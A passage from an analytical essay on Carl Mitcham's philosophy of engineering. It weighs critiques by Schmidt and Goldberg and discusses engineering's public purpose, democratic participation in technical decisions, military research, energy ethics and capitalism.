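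Differences in schooling do not justify the comparison with medicine and law. According to an essay at the Online Ethics Center, American engineers enter their profession with a single bachelor's degree, in which the humanities and social sciences commonly take up the equivalent of little more than one semester out of eight. American doctors and lawyers usually complete another degree first. But a future surgeon learns nothing about the ideal of health from an earlier degree in chemistry, and in Britain students can begin medicine or law straight from school.

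Some of Mitcham's own remarks also count against his position. In the 2013 exchange, he said that engineers, especially in the United States, have argued more than any other learned profession about what their education should contain, including how much of the humanities. He added that any critical examination of education raises philosophical questions. By continuing this argument, engineers at least partly address the purpose of their profession, even if their students hear little of the debate.

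The fourth premise is too broad, because engineering students do study safety. They calculate loads, add margins and learn from past collapses. They are much less likely to study welfare. Even with safety, engineers can calculate how likely a structure is to fail, but those calculations don't determine how much people should pay to make failure less likely.

A democrat might reject the fifth premise and argue that the public should decide what counts as welfare, through elections, markets and planning inquiries, and that engineers should carry out the decision. A profession with its own settled theory of the public good could be dangerous, as the technocrats' ambitions suggest. This is a good reason not to let engineers make the final decision, but they still have reason to study welfare, because an engineer who has thought about it can explain to the public how a project will affect it.

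### Schmidt and material well-being

Jon Alan Schmidt, a structural engineer in Kansas City, thinks engineering does have an ideal. *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics* (Schmidt, 2014) starts from Alasdair MacIntyre's virtue ethics. MacIntyre describes a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Its internal goods are those people can achieve only by taking part in it, such as a chess player's particular skill. External goods, such as money and status, are available in many other ways. Virtues are the qualities people need to achieve the internal goods.

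Schmidt looks for engineering's ideal by asking what perfection would put each profession out of work, as perfect health would for doctors and perfect justice would for lawyers. For engineers he considers satisfaction, but doubts that it ranks with health and justice. He rejects contentment because it is supposed to be independent of outward circumstances, which are all that engineers deal with. He rejects quality of life because doctors and lawyers contribute to it too, and because engineers often improve it for some people at the expense of others. He settles on material well-being, and insists that it must be the well-being of everyone.

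Schmidt calls material well-being the "proper purpose" of engineering. He borrows a distinction from the political theorist David Miller between self-contained practices, such as games, and purposive ones, which serve a wider social end. Material well-being is not an internal good in MacIntyre's sense, because the benefits of engineering reach far beyond engineers. But it also differs from an external good such as money, because engineering would lose its point if it did not serve material well-being.

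Material well-being answers the complaint that engineering has no ideal, but Schmidt's test is less decisive than it looks. Farmers and merchants also contribute to material well-being, and a new road can enrich one town while ruining shops in another, so the objections that ruled out quality of life as the ideal also apply to it. Schmidt partly accepts the second objection. He describes engineers' basic role in society as assessing, managing and communicating risk, including the risk that a project will leave some people worse off.

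Schmidt has a weaker answer to the complaint that engineers do not study their ideal. His best reply would be that they learn it through practice. He treats practical judgment as central, and says people acquire it more from experience and mentors than from lectures. He also cites a survey by James Trevelyan in which 180 novice engineers spent about sixty per cent of their time dealing directly with other people. Engineers may therefore learn more about human needs at work than their degrees would suggest. But Schmidt also holds that expertise is specific to a domain, and that experts behave like beginners outside it. Most of the people an engineer deals with at work are probably colleagues, contractors and clients. Years of coordinating them could make her an expert in getting a bridge built but teach her little about the people who will live beside it.

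### Goldberg's reply

Goldberg begins with the wording of Mitcham's London talk. Its title led him to expect a call for engineers to become more philosophical in general, and he was surprised that the talk was mainly about ethical aspiration. He argues that "philosophically weak" literally describes a profession that fails to reflect on its nature, its knowledge and its ethics. By his rough tests, a profession reflects on its nature if it studies its history, on its knowledge if it passes that knowledge on in forms suited to practice, and on its ethics if it has a code. A profession that meets at least two of the three tests counts as strong.

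| | Studies its history | Passes on its knowledge in suitable forms | Has a code of ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Business | No | Yes | No |
| Engineering | No | No | Yes |

Engineering still does poorly on Goldberg's tests, passing only the one for ethics, where Mitcham had found fault. Goldberg fails it on knowledge because engineers overlook how their models differ from those of science and mathematics, and how much they learn from case histories. He admits that the tests are crude, and the ethics test misses Mitcham's point that a code can tell engineers to hold public welfare paramount without giving them any idea what welfare is.

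Goldberg's institutional reply is stronger. He says doctors and lawyers mostly just serve their clients, and are well paid for it. Their work approximates health and justice because the institutions around them let everyone presume that serving the client also serves society. A defence lawyer doesn't need especially high ideals to do her utmost for a guilty client, because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge presides. Goldberg therefore calls medicine and law "ethically simple". An engineer whose client wants a cheap factory beside a river cannot presume that pleasing the client is good for the people downstream.

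Goldberg doubts that engineers could adopt an ideal of their own, because technology serves many values and people weigh them differently. He appeals to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose three villagers rank a pump, a road and a school. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers the road, then the school, then the pump, and the third prefers the school, then the pump, then the road. A majority then favours the pump over the road, the road over the school, and the school over the pump, so voting on pairs produces no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result.

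Arrow's theorem is too weak to support Goldberg's conclusion. Patients also disagree about how to rank a longer life, freedom from pain and the ability to walk, yet medicine still aims at health. Engineers could likewise share an ideal, though the theorem gives them reason to expect that it would not settle every dispute.

Goldberg's comparison with an army is more persuasive. In a benevolent army whose ideal is peace, a soldier cannot reliably predict what an action will lead to, or tell afterwards whether it made peace more likely, and can hardly isolate his own contribution. If every soldier followed his own judgment about peace, there would be no army left to act. Engineers in large organizations are in a similar position, although Goldberg does not think this excuses anyone from opposing unlawful or unethical orders.

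He also considers redesigning the institutions. Society could give engineers enough control to carry out their own vision of the good, which would be technocracy, or forbid them from ever making anything harmful, which would end most invention. The present arrangement, in which engineers work within regulated markets, lies between these extremes. Goldberg cites American health maintenance organizations as evidence that institutions matter. Their account managers and other staff have come between doctors and patients and made it harder for doctors to act solely in their patients' interests.

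That example also shows a limit of his reply. A doctor in such an organization finds it harder to act on the ideal of health, but health is still the ideal, and she still learned how a healthy body works. Looking at institutions helps explain how far professionals live up to an ideal, but it does not show whether the profession has one or teaches it. Goldberg was answering the 2008 talk and its call for higher aims, and he notes that the *Monist* paper took a somewhat different approach. His reply considerably weakens the idea that engineers would behave better if they had nobler goals, but it does much less to weaken the claim that their training leaves those goals unexamined.

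### What Mitcham conceded

In the foreword to the volume that contains this criticism, Mitcham told the editors, Goldberg among them, that his argument had "no more careful reader or insightful critic", and acknowledged a "need to re-think things". He did not specify which premise he would give up. According to Mody, Mitcham still sets engineering apart from other professions on this point in his 2020 book, but then presents Goldberg's counterargument and mostly defers to it.

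Mitcham's argument depends less on the comparison with medicine and law than it might seem to. Even if doctors and lawyers also neglect their ideals, engineers still have not studied public welfare. Mody draws much the same conclusion, that engineering needs a critical perspective on its aims whether or not other professions are better off.

Mitcham's later work moved closer to Goldberg's concern with institutions. In the 2013 exchange he had already singled out a chapter that used Adam Smith to raise questions about the kind of intention that can distort engineering practice. Colorado School of Mines' *Engineering and Capitalism* (2021), the notice for a talk he gave a year after the book appeared, identifies an important gap in his work and that of many others, the lack of a critical examination of how engineering in the English-speaking world relates to capitalism. Goldberg had treated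 the regulated market as a workable compromise, but it is also where someone else decides what most engineers will build.

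## Self-knowledge, the military and public control of engineering

Even if engineers were free to choose what to build, they would have no obvious right to choose for everyone else. Mitcham's political essays address this problem by shifting from how engineers behave to how a society governs engineering. In *The True Grand Challenge for Engineering*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2014, he borrows Shelley's phrase about poets and calls engineers "the unacknowledged legislators of the world".

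The title refers to a list of fourteen "Grand Challenges" that the US National Academy of Engineering published in 2008, including affordable solar energy, fusion power and better virtual reality. Mitcham thinks the list barely mentions the greatest challenge, which is for engineers and everyone else to think critically about how engineering changes the way people live. He calls this self-knowledge.

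The German philosopher Karl Jaspers called a period in the first millennium BCE the "Axial Age", when Confucius, the Buddha, Socrates, the Hebrew prophets and others began to question the ways of life they had inherited. Mitcham thinks a second Axial Age is beginning, in which people also stop simply accepting the physical world they inherit. The first taught limits, such as not to murder or steal, and he expects the second to teach limits on the use of technology. The parallel is more a hope than a finding, since Mesopotamian laws punished murder long before the Axial thinkers, and Mitcham himself complains that engineering makes almost no effort to give anyone the tools for such reflection.

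### Why engineers should study the humanities

Mitcham looks for those tools in the humanities, which he traces back to the first Axial Age. He describes three justifications that humanities teachers in engineering schools give for their courses. The usual, instrumental one is that engineers who write and speak well work better with colleagues and earn more respect from outsiders. An "enhanced instrumental" justification is that history, anthropology and similar subjects help engineers understand the society a project must fit into. Such courses also help engineering schools satisfy the accreditation board, ABET, whose eleven required outcomes included understanding the social effects of engineering. Mitcham gives most weight to the third justification, the intrinsic value of the humanities, which let students think about what it means to be human and what kind of world they want to build.

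The enhanced instrumental justification fits badly with the essay's politics. Courses that help engineers manage "alleged irrational resistance" could also help them push through a project that people have good reason to oppose. Mitcham's evidence for the intrinsic justification is mostly personal. He has taught at three engineering schools, and reports that when he invites engineers to reflect on their profession, few get beyond praising innovation and growth. He also describes a student who was tired of solving practical problems and wanted to think about the nature of reality. Such a student might gain a great deal from philosophy without becoming more thoughtful about engineering projects such as dams.

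Mitcham identifies a specific gap in the engineering curriculum. Codes of ethics make public safety, health and welfare primary obligations, yet he finds a field called safety engineering and none called health or welfare engineering. This supports his argument that engineering is philosophically inadequate, but he overstates the gap for health. Sanitary engineers, known in Britain as public health engineers, have worked for well over a century to keep sewage out of drinking water. Welfare has no comparable specialism, but creating one would not satisfy Mitcham. Every engineer has these obligations, so he wants students to examine safety, health and welfare throughout their degree.

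### The comparison with lawmaking

Mitcham's political argument has three premises:

1. The things engineers design and build shape people's lives as much as laws do.
2. Nobody should make laws without critical reflection, or without the involvement and consent of the people who will live under them.
3. Laws need reflection and consent because they shape people's lives, and not because of anything peculiar to law.

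It follows that engineering needs reflection and consent too. The third premise is a reconstruction, and critics have more reason to doubt it than the other premises.

The first premise has good support. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Langdon Winner had already described seemingly ordinary instruments as "enduring frameworks of social and political action". In a 2013 article on energy, Mitcham and Rolston give an example from rural Zanzibar, where electricity changed two customs without any new law. People associated electricity with safety, and the new lights relaxed, but did not remove, the restrictions on men and women sharing social space. Some people also stayed up watching television and missed morning prayers.

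One objection is that people can decline a product, such as a virtual reality headset, but must obey a law, such as a tax, even if they dislike it. On this view, people already consent to products by buying them, and elected governments supply the rest of the consent through regulators who can restrict or ban a product.

But a purchase shows only that the buyer consents. Suppose a town's bus costs $1,000 a day to run and carries 1,000 passengers at a dollar each. If 400 of them buy cars, the remaining 600 must pay about $1.67 each, and some of them will leave too. Every driver chose a car freely, but the people left without a bus never agreed to lose it. Regulators may not help these people, because regulators mostly consider whether a car is safe and clean enough, not whether a town should depend on cars. Regulators also tend to act late, a problem that midstream modulation was meant to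 solve.

Infrastructure is a hard case for both sides. It is where engineering most resembles lawmaking, because people who live below a dam cannot opt out of it, and infrastructure is often harder to undo than a law. A motorway through a neighbourhood may stand for a century, while a parliament can repeal a speed limit in an afternoon. But governments already handle much infrastructure somewhat as they handle laws, with votes on funding, planning inquiries and permits. A critic can therefore argue that governments already ask for consent in just the cases where people cannot opt out.

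That reply is weakest for technology that begins as a product and later becomes infrastructure. In 1900 a household could choose whether to own a car, but decades later many Americans could not get to work without one. They had voted for many roads in the meantime, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to depend on cars. Mitcham's argument works best for changes of this kind, which is a narrower conclusion than he draws.

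His remedies also address only half of that conclusion. He wants engineering schools to widen their curricula and even offer BA degrees in engineering, which would encourage reflection but give the public no say. He praises the Netherlands, which has a strong community of philosophers at its technological universities, and China, where the Academy of Engineering included long sessions on the philosophy of engineering in its twentieth-anniversary celebrations. China shows that a state can encourage engineers to philosophize without giving voters any power over what they build.

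### Experts and the public

The 2020 book includes an essay called "Should the Public Participate in Technical Decision Making?" Mitcham's other writing suggests two grounds for answering yes. One is the comparison with lawmaking. The other is Mitcham and Rolston's view that energy production raises questions of free and informed consent just as healthcare does. Requiring consent gives each person more control than lawmaking does, because a patient can refuse treatment whatever anyone else wants, while an outvoted citizen must still obey the law. But lawmaking is the more workable model, because requiring consent from each person would give every neighbour of a power station a veto.

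Participation could also change which problems engineers try to solve. *Great Problems of Grand Challenges* (Cech, 2012) introduces a set of critical essays on the National Academy's list of challenges. The eighteen people who chose the fourteen challenges were all engineers or scientists, and only three were women. Many of the challenges closely matched members' own companies or research. Cech asks whether a more varied committee would have chosen differently, since better virtual reality is of little use to people without enough food. The committee did include access to clean water, so it did not entirely overlook poorer people. Members of the public could comment through a website, but Cech found it unclear whether their comments had any effect.

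One argument for leaving technical decisions to experts is that these decisions depend on facts a vote can't change, such as how fast an aquifer refills. People who misjudge a risk may reject something useful or accept something dangerous. Those who attend a public meeting may also be less representative than an elected legislature. The philosophers Jonch-Clausen and Kappel use the dispute over genetically modified organisms to examine the common assumption that controversial technology requires public participation. Democracies delegate many decisions, including interest rates and drug approvals, and voters can still remove the politicians who delegated them. People can therefore consent to technology without everyone taking part in each decision.

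Laird (1993), in *Participatory Analysis, Democracy, and Technological Decision Making*, replies to part of this case. He argues that technical policy should not be exempt from democratic norms, and recommends forms of participation in which people learn about a problem as they help to decide it. This weakens the objection that the public knows too little. Laird also thinks that different forms suit different problems, so the work can be divided. In the village with the pump, a hydrologist should measure how fast the aquifer refills, but has no special authority to decide how to share the water. The two tasks cannot be fully separated, because someone must first decide what to measure.

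*Thinking Like A Citizen*, another essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, supports a proposal to put public participation offices, called "Engagement Innovation Offices", inside US federal agencies. It argues that changes of government and budget cuts would do more damage to a single central office.

The discussion has also spread well beyond the United States. In *Democracia en la frontera*, López Cerezo (2007) reviewed the main arguments for and against opening science and technology policy to citizens. He later contributed to Miller, Jerónimo and Zhu's *Thinking through Science and Technology*, a collection inspired by Mitcham's work, published in 2023 and in paperback in February 2025. Mitcham is among its thirty-five contributors, who pay particular attention to the movement of ideas between Western and Chinese scholars and to national and global policy. Their subjects also include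 subsistence farming by women in Ghana.

### Defence work and weapons

Military engineering is especially hard to open to the public because so much of it is secret. Mitcham has long been interested in its ethics. *Ethical issues associated with scientific and technological research for the military*, edited by Mitcham and Siekevitz (1989), presents the results of a conference held that January in Arlington, Virginia. In *Science, Technology, Engineering, and the Military*, an essay in the 2020 book, he complains that philosophers and engineers have largely ignored the subject. He suspects that engineers avoid it because so many of their jobs depend, directly or indirectly, on the military. He also notes that five leading histories of technology and war leave the word "engineering" out of their titles, and wonders whether this is an unconscious effort to dissociate the profession from its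 military origins.

American research grew more dependent on the military during the Second World War, when the War Department became a primary source of its funding. Afterwards, scientists and engineers led by Vannevar Bush lobbied for a civilian foundation in which researchers could set priorities without military interference. But the law that created the National Science Foundation included national defence among the foundation's purposes. Bush's plan would in any case have moved control from generals to experts, not to the public.

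Mitcham asks whether it is legitimate to use the fear of war to raise money for research, even when civilians benefit. Supporters of military funding can point to radar, satellites, computers and lasers. Mitcham says the military first funded and developed all of these, along with the transistor. He is not quite right about the transistor, because Bell Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company, invented it, although the military paid for much of its early development. These examples also can't show that civilian funding would have produced less.

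Mitcham regards the separation of military from civilian targets as one of the great moral achievements of early modern Europe. He argues that weapons of mass destruction undermined it by turning whole populations into targets again, as they had been when victorious armies slaughtered or enslaved the defeated. In his account, the neutron bomb replaced this distinction with one between living things and infrastructure, because it was meant to kill people and leave buildings standing. Its inventor, Samuel Cohen, thought this morally better than destroying both, since survivors or victors could use what remained.

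Both claims need qualifying. American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 with conventional incendiary bombs, so air forces could ignore the line between combatants and civilians without a new kind of weapon. Military planners wanted the neutron bomb mainly to stop tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. But unlike a soldier with a rifle, a crew that drops a hydrogen bomb on a city cannot spare the civilians in it. The bomb's designers therefore limit a commander's choices long before the commander gives an order, and in that respect they do resemble legislators.

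The essay also casts doubt on the peaceful purpose of engineering. Hume thought that people fight because goods are scarce, and that industry could bring peace by making them plentiful. If Tredgold took "use and convenience" from Hume, as Mitcham suggests, his definition contained something like a plan for peace. Plato and the historian Lewis Mumford thought almost the opposite, that exceptional wealth leads to war because others want to steal it and its owners must defend it. Mitcham asks, without answering, whether the first agricultural surpluses merely made armies possible or provoked war.

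### Energy and the limits of plenty

According to Mody, Mitcham critically analyses energy and policy, among other concepts, in the 2020 book. His doubts about energy go back at least to the article with Rolston, which begins with the anthropologist Leslie White. White summarized cultural development in the formula E × T = P, where E is energy, T is the technology for producing it and P is the resulting goods and services. He judged a culture "high or low" by how much energy it harnessed per person each year. Mitcham and Rolston call the belief that a culture advances as it harnesses more energy "type I" energy ethics.

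"Type II" energy ethics treats energy as good only up to a point. Mitcham and Rolston take the idea mainly from the social critic Ivan Illich, whose *Energy and Equity* appeared during the energy crisis of the 1970s. Illich used "equity" to mean something like a share in control. He argued that motors improve people's lives up to a certain level of energy use, but that above it only experts understand the system and citizens become consumers who depend on it. He put the threshold for transport at about 15 miles an hour.

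Mitcham and Rolston cite as evidence against White that some countries use less energy per person than others but score higher on quality of life. This counts against a simple link between energy and well-being, but it does not show where the threshold lies. The right limit may also depend on the use, since a speed limit of 15 miles an hour would suit most cyclists but delay ambulances. The experts whose power worried Illich would probably set and enforce any limit on energy use. Mitcham could reply that citizens should choose the limit themselves, though they might well vote for more energy. He returned to the subject in "Energy Ethics Outside the Box", a conversation in the journal *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* (2018).

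### Capitalism, the missing subject

Mitcham's lecture on capitalism began to fill the gap he had found in his own work. In an early notice for the talk at the Colorado School of Mines, he proposed to consider how far engineering "might or might not be complicit" in capitalism's problems and achievements. The school later announced that he would argue that engineering is complicit in both, and its calendar listed the lecture for 26 January 2021. Mitcham regarded the lecture as an appendix to the book and a pointer to further work.

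Capitalism complicates the comparison with lawmaking. If a company's owners decide what to build and its engineers work out how, the engineers are more like the officials who draft a bill than the legislators who vote on it. Teaching engineers to reflect might improve their work, but the owners would still decide what to build. Capitalism may also help explain why Mitcham heard so many engineers praise innovation and growth, since their employers depend on both.

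But capitalism can't be the whole explanation. Soviet engineers worked for a state that had abolished most private industry, and they still built nuclear weapons and diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea. *A History of Fabrication and Action* (Wang, Care and colleagues, 2026) traces a much older pattern in which others set the aims of people who make things. Free citizens set those aims in Aristotle's philosophy, the market in the work of eighteenth-century British economists, and policymakers in twentieth-century America.

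Wang and colleagues also argue that reformers have told engineers for more than half a century that they are responsible for the effects of technology, with disappointing results. They cite the inadequate response to climate change. This does not show that the appeal to responsibility was the mistake, because engineers may have accepted responsibility but lacked the power to act on it. Wang and colleagues would prefer engineers to see themselves as public leaders who can change what their profession is for, which is close to Mitcham's picture of them as legislators, but engineers who took that view would still need employers willing to build something different.
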